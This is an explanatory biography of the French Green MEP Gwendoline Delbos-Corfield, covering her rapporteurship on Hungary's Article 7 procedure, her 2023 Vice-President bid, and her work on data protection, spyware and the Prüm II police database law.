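# Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield: French Green politician and former Member of the European Parliament

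## Who is Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, and how did she reach the European Parliament?

Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield is a French politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. She belongs to the French Green party, Europe Écologie Les Verts (EELV), now called Les Écologistes. In Parliament she became known for leading its work on the rule of law in Hungary. She also worked on police databases and spyware, and joined the effort to ban biometric surveillance, the monitoring of people in public places by their faces or other bodily features.

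### Grenoble, the region and the party

Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield was born in 1977 in Solihull, in the English Midlands, and grew up in Ivry-sur-Seine, just outside Paris. She moved to Grenoble, in the French Alps, to study politics, and first held elected office there, on the city council from 2008 to 2014. She also sat on the council of Rhône-Alpes, the region that then included Grenoble and Lyon, from 2010 to 2015.

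Delbos-Corfield also served twice on EELV's executive board, where she was responsible for regions and Europe from 2011 to 2013 and for networks and training programmes from 2017 to 2019. From 2012 to 2019 she sat on the executive committee of the European Green Party, which brings together Green parties from across the continent. These dates come from *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield for Vice-President of the European Parliament*, a campaign page by Greens/EFA, her group in the Parliament, which unites Green parties with regionalist and some other members. If they are right, she held four posts at once for part of 2012 and 2013, one each in the city, the region, the national party and the European party.

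Sources differ slightly on when the European post began. Delbos-Corfield (2024) dated it from June 2014 in *Déclaration d'intérêts privés des députés*, the declaration of private interests that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) must file. But the form asks only about the three years before an MEP takes office, so she did not need to give the full span. Her biography in the Green European Foundation's *Board of Directors* and her group both give 2012, which is probably the right year.

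The declaration also lists net payments in 2018 of 9,400 euros from the European Green Party and 6,600 from EELV. That December she became chief of staff at the Grenoble metropolitan authority, which runs shared services for the city and its neighbours. The job paid her 2,648 euros net in 2018 and 16,278 in 2019. The 2019 figure is about six months' pay at the same rate, which is consistent with her leaving for Brussels that summer.

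Delbos-Corfield reached the European Parliament as a party organiser with a long record in local politics. Her portfolios had covered regions, Europe, networks and training, but not policing or digital technology. She had a constant interest in European politics. In January 2017 the *Green European Journal*, a political magazine, published an interview under her name with the essayist Raphaël Glucksmann and the Italian Green Monica Frassoni about the Union's need for politics that cross national borders.

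### The 2019 election

France elects its MEPs from national lists. Every list with at least 5 percent of the vote gets a proportional share of the seats, and its candidates take them in list order. The lower a candidate is on the list, the more seats it must win for her to be elected.

Delbos-Corfield was twelfth on the Green list in the May 2019 European election. The list, led by the sitting MEP Yannick Jadot, won about 13.5 percent of the vote and came third, behind the far-right Rassemblement national and the list that backed President Emmanuel Macron. The Greens received twelve seats immediately, the last of which went to Delbos-Corfield. They gained a thirteenth in early 2020, when the United Kingdom left the Union and some British seats passed to France.

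### Posts in the Parliament

MEPs sit in political groups, not by country, and the French Greens joined the Greens/EFA group. Most of the detailed work happens in committees, each with its own policy field, before the whole chamber votes.

For each file, the committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, an MEP who drafts the Parliament's text, seeks a majority for it and leads the work until the final vote. The other political groups can each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates for that group. Other MEPs propose amendments, and the committee and then the full Parliament decide what stays in, so a rapporteur can end up presenting a text that differs a good deal from her draft. A shadow rapporteur has even less control, because her bargaining power depends largely on whether the rapporteur needs her group's votes.

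Committees also have full and substitute members. Substitutes can speak and take on files, even as rapporteur, but they vote only in place of an absent full member. Delbos-Corfield was only ever a substitute on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). That committee handled the Hungary file, for which she was rapporteur, and much of the legislation on policing and surveillance.

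She was a vice-chair of the Greens/EFA group from 2019 until January 2022, and a vice-chair of the Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality from 2019 to 2020. When she ran for Vice-President in January 2023, she was still a full member of the women's rights committee and sat on the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, which deals with the Union's treaties and institutions. She was also a full member of the Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, which secretly takes over a phone.

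Greens/EFA also listed several lesser assignments. She was a substitute on a special committee on foreign interference in European democracies, a member of the delegation to the joint assembly with the British Parliament, and a substitute on the delegations for Türkiye, Serbia and the Nordic and Alpine neighbours. These memberships alone don't show how much work she did. Her best-known file came through LIBE, even though her formal standing was weakest there.

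### The bid for Vice-President

In January 2023 she ran for one of the Parliament's fourteen vice-presidencies. Vice-Presidents can chair debates in the President's place and sit in the Bureau. The Bureau draws up the Parliament's preliminary draft budget and decides administrative, staff and organisational matters, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Vice-Presidents and Quaestors*.

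The vacancy arose on 13 December 2022, when the Parliament removed the Greek Socialist Eva Kaili as Vice-President. Belgian authorities had detained her in the case known as Qatargate, which Belga's *Marc Angel succeeds Eva Kaili as Vice-President of the European Parliament* describes as investigations into corruption by countries including Qatar and Morocco. Kaili has denied wrongdoing. On 11 January, Greens/EFA (2023) announced Delbos-Corfield as its candidate and pointed to her record on corruption and the rule of law, including her recent work on the Hungary file.

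She ran on corruption inside the institution itself. In her own statement she asked for better protection for staff who report wrongdoing, an independent ethics body with powers of investigation, compulsory registration of lobby meetings, and the entry of non-EU countries in the Union's register of lobbyists. The longer programme, written in the group's name, went further:

- MEPs would declare their assets at the start and end of each term, along with side jobs, gifts and any travel that the Parliament had not paid for.
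- Outside experts would help to monitor MEPs' conduct, and anyone could file a complaint.
- Penalties for breaking the rules would no longer depend on the President's discretion alone.
- Former MEPs would face a "cooling off" period before they could use their old position to influence policy.

She could not have delivered all this as a Vice-President. A seat in the Bureau would have given her a say in the parts that concerned the Parliament's internal rules. But protecting staff required a change to the Staff Regulations, which are EU law, and an ethics body for all the institutions needed the consent of the others. The programme is better read as a statement of what the Greens wanted done in response to the scandal than as a plan for the office.

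MEPs voted by secret ballot in Strasbourg on 18 January 2023. Her opponents were Marc Angel, a Luxembourger from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), which was Kaili's former group, and Annalisa Tardino, an Italian from the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID). Angel won in the second round, with these figures from Agence Europe, a Brussels news service:

| | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
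| Marc Angel (S&D) | 263 | 307 |
| Annalisa Tardino (ID) | 179 | 185 |
| Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield (Greens/EFA) | 113 | 98 |
| Abstentions | 93 | 55 |
| Votes needed to win | 278 | 296 |

She finished third, but about forty of her first-round votes must have come from outside Greens/EFA, which had a little over 70 members. The ballot was secret, so it is not known who cast them. In the second round, abstentions fell by 38, Angel gained 44 votes and she lost 15. Some MEPs seem to have used the first ballot to protest and then backed Angel in the second.

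That would fit Agence Europe's *Marc Angel elected Vice-President of European Parliament*, which took the result as proof that a mid-term deal between the centre-right European People's Party, the S&D and the liberal Renew Europe had held, despite signs of dissent in some groups. In a Greens/EFA statement after the vote, Terry Reintke, who led the group, complained of "power games and backdoor deals among the biggest groups" and called Delbos-Corfield the candidate with the most expertise on ethics and corruption.

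Reintke was involved in the contest, and at least part of the outcome has a more ordinary explanation. The groups normally try to share out the vice-presidencies according to their size, and the empty seat had belonged to the S&D, so Angel's election kept that balance. The Greens were asking the Parliament to set the custom aside because of the scandal, and most MEPs did not want to.

### After the Parliament

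In the June 2024 European election, the French Green list, led by Marie Toussaint, took about 5.5 percent of the vote, barely above the threshold for winning seats. The delegation shrank from thirteen members to five, and Delbos-Corfield was not among them. Europe Écologie's brochure on the new delegation (2024) lists Mélissa Camara, one of the Greens elected that year, under both LIBE and the women's rights committee, where Delbos-Corfield had also worked.

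Her term ended on 15 July 2024. On the same day she became co-president of the Green European Foundation, alongside the Austrian Dagmar Tutschek (Hubbard, Msika et al., 2025, *Annual Report 2024*). The foundation publishes research, trains activists and organises debates. It has ties to the European Green Party but is formally independent of it. Its funding is almost entirely public, and the European Parliament supplied about 2.55 million of its 2.72 million euros of revenue in 2024.

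She had belonged to the foundation's general assembly since 2016 and, by her group's account, to its board since 2021. Her February 2024 declaration as an MEP listed the unpaid board seat as her only outside position. The board sets the foundation's strategy and chooses the co-presidents from among its members, while a director and staff run the programmes. In her first months as co-president, the foundation held its yearly European Green Academy in Brussels, with more than 300 participants from 42 countries, and began consulting its members on a strategy for 2025 to 2030.

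She has since left the post. The Green European Foundation now lists Meyrem Almaci and Benoit Monange as co-presidents and no longer lists Delbos-Corfield on its board. She probably left around October 2025, when the three-year term of the board elected in October 2022 ended. The Green European Journal's profile, *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield*, still lists her as co-president, but the foundation's own list is the better source.

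That profile is more useful as a record of her writing. In September 2022 she wrote about the new Green members of the French national parliament, and in December 2023 about the reform and enlargement of the European Union. After leaving office, she returned to the issue that had made her known, the decline of liberal democracy in Hungary. In "Documenting Erosion", which the journal published in April 2025, she and two other former Green MEPs recount their efforts to halt that decline.

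## What did she do as the Parliament's rapporteur on Hungary?

Delbos-Corfield was the Parliament's rapporteur on Hungary from September 2019 until her term ended in July 2024. Viktor Orbán was Hungary's prime minister throughout. His party, Fidesz, and its ally had won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution and remake the courts, the media market and the electoral system. Before she arrived, the Parliament had accused Orbán's government of endangering the EU's founding values. Her job was to keep that case up to date and press the other EU institutions to act on it.

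### How Article 7 works

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the founding values, including democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Article 7 sets out what the Union can do when a member state endangers or breaches them. Two separate bodies take the decisions. Ministers from the national governments meet in the Council, and the heads of state or government meet in the European Council.

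| Step | Who can start it | Who decides | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) | A third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission | The Council, with the Parliament's consent | Four-fifths of the states | Finding of a "clear risk of a serious breach" |
| Article 7(2) | A third of the member states or the Commission | The European Council, with the Parliament's consent | Unanimity, though abstentions do not block | Finding of a "serious and persistent breach" |
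| Article 7(3) | Follows an Article 7(2) finding | The Council | 72 percent of the states, with 65 percent of their population | Suspension of some membership rights, such as the vote in the Council |

The treaty excludes the accused state from both the vote and the count, leaving 26 of the Union's 27 states. Four-fifths of them, which rounds up to 21, must agree that there is a clear risk, so six can block the finding. Suspending rights under Article 7(3) would take 19.

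An Article 7(1) finding is a warning and carries no penalty. The Council must hear the accused government before voting on a finding. It can also send that government recommendations, which require the same 21 votes.

The main obstacle to a penalty is Article 7(2), under which a single friendly government can veto the finding that a penalty requires. For years Hungary could count on Poland, which faced its own Article 7 procedure from 2017 to 2024. The Parliament cannot start the Article 7(2) step.

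### Taking over from Judith Sargentini

The Greens/EFA group had held the Hungary file for years. Rui Tavares, a Portuguese member of the group, wrote the Parliament's first major report on the subject in 2013, when there was no majority for Article 7. Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green, got permission to draft an Article 7 proposal in 2017. The Liberals wanted to vote on it before Christmas, but she waited until after Hungary's April 2018 election because she thought the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which then included Fidesz, would never support her just before an election.

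On 12 September 2018 the Parliament adopted Sargentini's report by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. It had never before used its right to start the procedure. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so the result depended on whether abstentions counted. The share in favour was 69 percent without them but 65 percent, too low to pass, if they were included. Hungary challenged the result at the Court of Justice of the EU, which sided with the Parliament in June 2021.

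After the 2019 election, the political groups quickly agreed that the Greens would keep the Hungary file. Delbos-Corfield became rapporteur on 4 September, according to Parltrack, an independent database of the Parliament's work. In "Documenting Erosion", a joint interview with the journalist Katalin Halmai, she recalled travelling to the Netherlands to consult Sargentini, who prepared her for the difficulties.

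Her task differed from Sargentini's because the Parliament had already used its main power, the right to start the procedure. She had to persuade governments and the Commission, and she told Halmai that this "took a lot of diplomacy, which I was not prepared for".

Her work became easier in one respect when Fidesz left the EPP group in March 2021, because the largest group in the Parliament no longer had a member party to protect. She remembered this as happening after "very few months", but it was a year and a half into her work.

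She led a delegation of the civil liberties committee, LIBE, to Budapest from 29 September to 1 October 2021, after the pandemic had delayed the trip several times. The delegation met officials, opposition parties, cultural institutions and civil society groups. It concluded that the situation had deteriorated since 2018.

### The 2022 report

The Parliament must consent before the Council can make an Article 7(1) finding. While the Council deliberates, the Parliament can state its position in a non-binding interim report. Delbos-Corfield decided to write one because the Council had made so little progress. Only three of the eight governments that had held the Council's six-month rotating presidency since the 2018 vote had organised hearings of Hungary.

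The European Parliament's *Interim report on the proposal for a Council decision* (2022) follows the plan of Sargentini's report and covers the same twelve areas:

- the constitutional and electoral system
- the independence of judges and other institutions
- corruption and conflicts of interest
- privacy and data protection
- freedom of expression
- academic freedom
- freedom of religion
- freedom of association
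- equal treatment, including LGBTIQ rights
- the rights of minorities, including Roma and Jews
- the rights of migrants, asylum seekers and refugees
- economic and social rights

Most of the text is evidence that Delbos-Corfield compiled from the Commission, the Council of Europe, the United Nations, European courts and other outside bodies. The version that LIBE adopted in July 2022 has 120 recitals of evidence and only nine paragraphs of conclusions and demands. The full Parliament kept its central conclusions.

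On elections, the report relies mainly on the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which sent a full observation mission to the April 2022 vote, a rare step in an EU country. Its observers found the election professionally run but "marred by the absence of a level playing field". They cited overlapping government and ruling-party messages, opaque campaign finance and biased news coverage. The report adds that redrawn constituencies and a system of compensation for the winner put the opposition at a disadvantage.

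New rules allowed members of Hungary's Constitutional Court to move to the supreme court, the Kúria, outside the normal procedure, and the Hungarian parliament used them to choose a new Kúria president. The National Judicial Council, the judges' own supervisory body, had rejected the nominee by 13 votes to 1. A UN expert wrote that the appointment might amount to an attack on judicial independence.

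According to the corruption chapter, the EU's anti-fraud office recommended that the Commission recover 2.2 percent of what Hungary had received from the main regional and farm funds between 2016 and 2020. No member state had a higher rate, and the Union average was 0.29 percent.

The Parliament concluded from all this that Hungary had become a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". In its press release, it defined this as a constitutional system that holds elections but lacks "respect for democratic norms and standards". The phrase combines two labels from democracy rankings. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, called Hungary an electoral autocracy, and the American organisation Freedom House called it a hybrid regime.

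The rankings differed, though. The report records that the Economist Intelligence Unit still classed Hungary as a "flawed democracy". So there was strong support for the view that Hungarian democracy had declined badly, but less for the claim that it had ended.

In the report, MEPs asked the Council to hold a hearing under every presidency, publish full minutes and send Hungary recommendations with deadlines. They pointed out that none of this required unanimity, and warned that further delay would itself breach the rule of law. They also wanted the Commission to bring more court cases and use its power over EU funding, in particular by refusing to approve Hungary's plan for spending EU pandemic recovery funds until the country had complied with the relevant recommendations and court judgments.

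### The vote and the objections

LIBE adopted the draft by 47 votes to 10, with 2 abstentions, according to a European Parliament press release. The full Parliament approved it on 15 September 2022 by 433 votes to 123, with 28 abstentions. Delbos-Corfield said afterwards that "Hungary is not a democracy", which was blunter than the Parliament's own headline that Hungary was no longer a "full democracy".

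She also called the size of the majority unprecedented. It was 78 percent of the votes for and against, compared with 69 percent for Sargentini's in 2018. Fifteen fewer MEPs voted in favour than in 2018, but the Parliament had shrunk by then because of Brexit.

Fidesz accused a "leftist" Parliament of attacking Hungary while Europeans suffered from an energy crisis that the party blamed on EU sanctions, according to DT Next's *European Parliament slammed for attacking Hungary amidst crises* (2022). But the Socialists, the Greens and the Left together had only about 255 of the 705 seats, and the liberals had about a hundred more, so dozens of votes must have come from the centre right.

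Seven MEPs from the right and far right argued against the report more fully in a minority position attached to it. They included Balázs Hidvéghi of Fidesz and Annalisa Tardino, who ran against Delbos-Corfield for Vice-President the following January. Two others, Jean-Paul Garraud and Jadwiga Wiśniewska, were shadow rapporteurs on the file. The seven said the report was subjective, applied double standards, revived settled cases and covered matters that belong to the member states. They also wrote that it "fails to point to any actual breach of the rule of law".

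That last charge is wrong, because the report cites several judgments in which the Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken EU law. Ignoring a court's judgment is a clear breach of the rule of law, and in November 2021 the Commission asked the Court to fine Hungary for not complying with a 2020 ruling on asylum.

The complaint about national powers is also weak. Article 7 protects the Union's values in general, so the Union can examine a state's conduct even in fields that only the state governs.

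The objection to old and marginal cases has more merit. Hungary had repealed its law on foreign donations to civil society groups in 2021, although the report describes continuing pressure on those groups. The chapter on economic and social rights includes Council advice on fiscal reform and the shortage of health workers, which is similar to advice that member states routinely receive. Such items did not strengthen the accusation. The report also compares Hungary with other countries only through rankings and a few statistics, so it offers little evidence against the charge of double standards.

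Delbos-Corfield defended herself against the charge of bias by stressing, in the explanatory statement, that she had relied on international bodies, court rulings and recognised indices. This is a good answer on individual cases but a weaker one on the overall verdict, because the indices rest partly on expert judgement.

### What the Council and the Commission did

The report achieved almost nothing on Article 7. The Council held more hearings but never voted on whether there was a clear risk, and it sent Hungary no recommendations. In April 2024, in Greens/EFA's *Final report on Hungary shows damning picture on rule of law*, Delbos-Corfield was still asking the Council to "finally issue recommendations". That day, the Parliament adopted its last Hungary resolution of her term, which called for an assessment of whether the breaches were serious and persistent, the test in Article 7(2). Only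 the Commission or a group of member states could propose such a finding, and neither did.

Since 2021 the Conditionality Regulation has allowed the Council to withhold EU funds from a member state when breaches of the rule of law put the Union's budget at risk. On 18 September 2022, three days after the vote on the report, the Commission proposed withholding 7.5 billion euros from Hungary, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council has three months to decide on proposal to deprive Hungary*. This was money from the cohesion funds, which support poorer regions. In December the Council suspended about 6.3 billion euros.

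The vote almost certainly did not prompt the proposal, despite the timing. The Commission had opened the case on 27 April, and its exchanges with Hungary ran until mid-September, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). At most, the report made it harder for the Commission to back down. Tamas Csonka (2022), in *European Parliament report names Hungary as 'hybrid regime of electoral autocracy'*, likewise described it as pressure on the Commission not to compromise with Orbán.

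In November 2022, the Parliament repeated its demand that the Commission withhold approval of Hungary's recovery plan. The Commission approved the plan within days, but it made regular payments depend on 27 conditions, many of them about corruption and the courts, and most of the money was not paid out.

In December 2023, the Commission released about 10.2 billion euros of cohesion money that it had blocked under separate rules, saying that Hungary's new judiciary laws met its requirements. The release came on the eve of a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Parliament took the Commission to court over the decision. The suspension of the 6.3 billion euros stayed in force.

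Financial pressure had some effect inside Hungary. In October 2025 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, reported that the conditions on EU funds had led to changes in the law, although many were "merely formal". The Article 7 hearings led to no comparable change. The 2022 report had called for both kinds of pressure, and the financial pressure was already under way when MEPs voted on it.

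### Hungary since 2024

Tineke Strik, a Dutch Green, took over as rapporteur after the 2024 election. She led a new delegation to Hungary and found no improvement, according to European Interest's *MEPs conclude rule of law mission in Hungary*. In September 2025 LIBE debated her draft of a second interim report, which called for "consequences" for persistent breaches. The Parliament adopted a new resolution on Hungary later that year.

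Delbos-Corfield's interview with Halmai appeared on 15 April 2025. The day before, the Hungarian parliament had amended the constitution again, weeks after it passed a law restricting Pride marches and other assemblies. She said she was "not very optimistic about Hungary". She mostly blamed the Council, which she thought could have changed the situation if it had acted earlier. She also thought Hungary should not have been allowed to hold the rotating presidency in the second half of 2024. In her view, Orbán had taught the European far right that it was better off staying in the Union, taking its money and breaking its rules.

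"I never thought that we would be saving Hungary", she told Halmai, though she believed that the Parliament had alerted more people and won allies in the Commission and the Council. Tavares thought the three reports could also serve as a record of what Fidesz had dismantled, and in what order, if Hungarians ever wanted to restore their democracy. He imagined somebody using it in ten or twenty years.

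The chance came much sooner, when Orbán lost power in the 2026 election and Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, became prime minister. The result is compatible with the label "electoral autocracy", because by the Parliament's definition such a regime still holds elections, and its rulers can lose them. But it shows that Hungarian voters could still remove their government, which is hard to reconcile with the bluntest version of the claim, that Hungary was "not a democracy".

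The centre-right EPP Group has since declared, in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, that the country no longer breaches EU values, and has praised the new government's reforms. The EPP has an interest in ending the procedure because Magyar's party, Tisza, belongs to it. By September, MEPs were on course to end the procedure, with a mission to Hungary planned for October and a final decision expected in early 2027, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

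That timetable is now in doubt. The Socialists want further democratic reforms first, and the dispute has become linked to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle of posts, as Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported on 7 December. According to Euronews' Hungarian edition, EPP sources blamed the Socialists' harder line on lobbying by Klára Dobrev, a left-wing Hungarian politician. Several liberal and Green MEPs agree with the Socialists that it is too early to end the scrutiny.

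## How did she come to work on surveillance and AI?

Delbos-Corfield came to work on surveillance gradually, through files that reached the civil liberties committee, LIBE, while she was working on Hungary. She does not seem to have explained why she took them on, so any account of her path is an inference from her record. Her biography for a Youth Initiative for Human Rights summit lists digital rights among her fields but gives no reasons.

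Parltrack's *25 Shadow reports of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* starts with a May 2020 report on the automated exchange of fingerprints with British police under the Prüm rules on police databases. The rules are named after the German town where seven countries signed a treaty on police cooperation in 2005. She later worked on the law that expanded them. The 25 reports don't suggest that she planned to specialise in this area, since most are about gender equality, the courts or the Parliament's own procedures, and only two dealt directly with biometric data held by the police.

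### Data transfers to Britain and the United States

Companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU once the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. In July 2020, in the case known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice struck down the decision covering transfers to the United States, ruling that American surveillance programmes went further than necessary and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy against them.

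The Commission proposed an adequacy decision for the United Kingdom in February 2021. Delbos-Corfield followed the proposal in LIBE as shadow rapporteur for her group, Greens/EFA, and called the plan wrong. The group objected to British mass surveillance and weak enforcement of data protection law. LIBE passed a critical resolution by 37 votes to 30, with one abstention, according to IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals. The committee wanted national authorities to suspend data transfers wherever British agencies could have indiscriminate access, unless the Commission changed its plans. The full Parliament narrowly agreed, but such resolutions do not bind the Commission, which approved the transfers that June.

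She continued to follow the issue when Britain moved to loosen its data protection law. After British officials presented the reform to MEPs, she said it was "all about growth and innovation and nothing about human rights", according to IAPP's *MEPs take issue with UK GDPR reform plans*. She, Bricmont and colleagues also submitted a written question to the Commission, *Reform of UK data protection framework* (2023), warning that the bill could make it harder to contest automated decisions.

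EU-US data transfers came up again in 2023, when the Commission was preparing a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2023/2501(RSP)* shows her trying to make LIBE's draft resolution more critical. She wanted to replace "acknowledges" with "takes note of" in a passage on American efforts to limit surveillance. She also pointed out that the new complaints mechanism covered access to data by public authorities, while companies could largely choose how to settle disputes over commercial misuse. The Parliament urged the Commission not to adopt the framework, but the Commission adopted it in July.

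### AI in schools

Her first detailed work on AI was about education. In 2020 the Parliament's culture committee was preparing a resolution on AI in education, culture and broadcasting. Delbos-Corfield was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur for two of the opinions other committees gave on it, those of the civil liberties committee (LIBE) and the women's rights committee. Parltrack's *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2020/2017(INI)* contains her 19 amendments.

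In LIBE she concentrated on decisions about individual pupils. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and generally gives people the right to have a human intervene. She wanted schools to follow these rules strictly because their decisions affect children's future chances. She also said that using recently developed AI tools for school admissions was unlawful under EU data protection law. That was too broad, since the GDPR allows some automated decisions, for example when a national law authorises them and provides safeguards.

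Her amendments in the women's rights committee were mostly about bias. She blamed it on incomplete data and on the narrow group of people who design and finance AI, whom she described as mostly white, wealthy, highly educated men. She asked for studies of AI's effects on women before any new legislation, and for independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups to get access to data about algorithms' effects. She also wanted education included among the high-risk uses of AI that the Commission was planning to regulate. The AI Act later classed admissions and some other uses in education as high-risk, though she was one of many who had asked for this.

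She did not oppose AI in schools as such. Some amendments supported better data and techniques for correcting bias. According to Parltrack, the final resolution passed by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions, so concern about AI in education was not a fringe position.

### Pegasus and Hungary

Her work on surveillance and her work on Hungary both involved spyware. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything. The operator can then access messages, photos, passwords and location, and turn on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because Pegasus can read messages on the phone before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

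In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that a leaked list of possible targets included about 300 Hungarian phone numbers, some belonging to journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. Being on the list did not prove that a phone had been infected, but forensic tests found traces of Pegasus on several of the phones. That November Lajos Kósa, a senior Fidesz politician, confirmed that Hungary's interior ministry had bought the software. The government maintained that all its surveillance was legal.

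The surveillance may have been legal under Hungarian law, which allowed the justice minister to authorise surveillance for national security without asking a judge. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* that this system lacked sufficient safeguards and violated the right to privacy. The privacy section of Delbos-Corfield's 2022 report on Hungary draws on that judgment, which Hungary had not implemented, and on the Pegasus revelations. Surveillance was part of her case about the rule of law because a member of the government could approve spying on its critics and no independent body could stop it.

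Delbos-Corfield sat on the Parliament's spyware inquiry, which ran from March 2022 to July 2023. Parltrack's *96 Plenary speeches of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* lists three debates on Pegasus, the first before the inquiry began, and one on wiretapping in Greece.

The committee of inquiry, whose rapporteur was the Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld, concluded that Hungary's government had used Pegasus as part of a deliberate campaign against media freedom and freedom of expression. The committee could not compel governments to hand over documents or officials to testify, so it relied heavily on journalists, forensic researchers and victims. In June 2023 the Parliament called for strict conditions on spyware, including authorisation by a judge. The Commission had not proposed a law to impose them by the time Delbos-Corfield left office.

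### One face search under Prüm II

Her own position is easiest to follow on Prüm II, for which she was again the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur. The original Prüm rules, which became EU law in 2008, let police search one another's databases of DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Countries connected their databases in pairs, so each needed at least 26 connections for each kind of data. In December 2021 the Commission proposed a central router for DNA and fingerprints, so that each country would need only one connection. The Commission also wanted to add facial images and police records, and to include Europol, the EU's police agency.

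Suppose that police in Lyon have a security-camera image of somebody smashing a shop window, and do not know who it is. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) sets out how they could search for that face abroad:

1. The police check that they may search. The search must belong to an individual case, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year under French law. Damaging someone's property carries up to two. The police also record the reason for the search.
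2. They send the image to the router, hosted by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police, border and migration databases. The request contains the image and reference numbers, but no name.
3. The router passes the image to some or all of the other countries and to Europol. The national databases hold pictures of suspects, convicted people and, where national law permits, victims.
4. Each database compares the faces automatically and returns any matching images, still without names. The router can rank them by similarity.
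5. A qualified member of staff in France compares the images by eye and can confirm a match.
6. If the matching image came from Belgium, France sends Belgium a description of the facts and the offence. Belgium can then weigh whether the request is proportionate, and a human must decide whether to release the data.
7. Belgium returns the "core data", such as the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and the offence for which police took the picture. It has 48 hours, or longer if a judge must first approve.

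The images stay in the national databases, so Prüm II does not create a single European collection of faces. It also does not provide for live facial recognition in the street, but a street camera can supply the image for a search, as in this example.

The main technical risk is a false match. If software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 20 million pictures would return about 20 innocent people. Connecting more databases therefore leads to more false matches, even if the software is no less accurate. The manual check should remove most of them, but people also make mistakes with similar faces.

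### What she tried to change

Delbos-Corfield tabled 83 amendments in LIBE, which Parltrack's *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2021/0410(COD)* gives in full. The main differences between the three texts were these:

| | Commission, 2021 | Delbos-Corfield | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial images | Included | Removed | Included |
| Police records | Voluntary exchange | Removed | Voluntary exchange |
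| Offences that allow a face search | Any | None | Maximum sentence of at least one year |
| Offences that allow a DNA or fingerprint search | Any | Listed offences with a maximum of at least three years | Any |
| Arrest on a match alone | No rule | Forbidden | No rule |
| Deadline for core data | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Storage of search logs | One year | Three years | Three years |
| Searches for missing people | Allowed | Removed | Allowed if national law provides for them |

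Under her amendments, the police in Lyon could not have searched for the face at all. They also could not have searched abroad for DNA from the blood on the broken glass, because the offence carries only two years in prison. The Commission's proposal and the final law allow both searches.

To pass her test, an offence had to meet the three-year minimum and also be on the list used for the European Arrest Warrant, which includes terrorism, murder and human trafficking. Ordinary theft carries three years in France but is not on the list, so it would have failed too.

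As well as stopping the expansion of Prüm, her amendments would have taken away powers police already had, because they had been able to search for DNA and fingerprints without any such limit since 2008. The amendments would also have ended searches for missing people, although she left a reference to them in the preamble. It is hard to imagine national governments accepting either change.

Her proposals on how police use a match were easier to defend. Police would have needed other evidence before making an arrest, which is sensible because the technology is bound to produce some false matches. She wanted the country that held the data to do its own human review before it released even the matching DNA profile. Countries would also have had to delete data within three months of an acquittal or a decision not to charge, unless national law gave a specific reason to keep it. None of these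 rules is in the final law.

Some of the law resembles what she asked for. Countries must assess the risks to data protection before they connect a database, and logs of searches are kept for three years. The 48-hour deadline is halfway between the Commission's figure and hers. She may have helped bring about these changes, but the negotiations were held in private and other groups also wanted safeguards.

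### The debate of 7 February 2024

The European Parliament debated the final text the evening before the vote. Delbos-Corfield told the chamber that the Greens and the Pirates, who sat in the same group, were "very concerned". She argued that nobody had shown that even the original Prüm rules were necessary and proportionate. She objected to searches for "so-called crime prevention" before anyone had committed a crime, and doubted that the law would survive at the Court of Justice. She also said that French police arrested people merely for attending protests, and that they would then "enter this famous database".

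There is no such single database, but the worry about protesters has some basis. In France, it is an offence to join a group that is preparing violence or damage, and police have often used this offence at demonstrations. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, which just meets the threshold for a face search under Prüm II.

Paulo Rangel, the law's rapporteur and a Portuguese member of the centre-right EPP, called it a "win-win" for policing and fundamental rights. He said that more than 70 percent of criminal organisations were active in more than three member states, and that the new system protected privacy better because it kept searches anonymous and required human checks. The old system also withheld names at first, so anonymity was not an improvement, and the explicit human checks are a better argument for his privacy claim.

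Ylva Johansson, the Swedish commissioner for home affairs, gave three examples of how Prüm had helped the police. DNA on a knife in The Hague led to a suspect known in France, and DNA from cash machine robberies in Estonia helped break up a gang. In France, fingerprints from petty thefts against tourists exposed a network that was also involved in human trafficking. These cases are weak evidence for adding facial images, because police could already exchange DNA and fingerprints. Johansson's argument for adding them was that a picture is often the only lead.

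The French case is still awkward for Delbos-Corfield, because petty theft would not have passed her test and the search that exposed the traffickers might never have taken place. Her amendments would have protected many people suspected of minor offences, but they would also have hindered some investigations.

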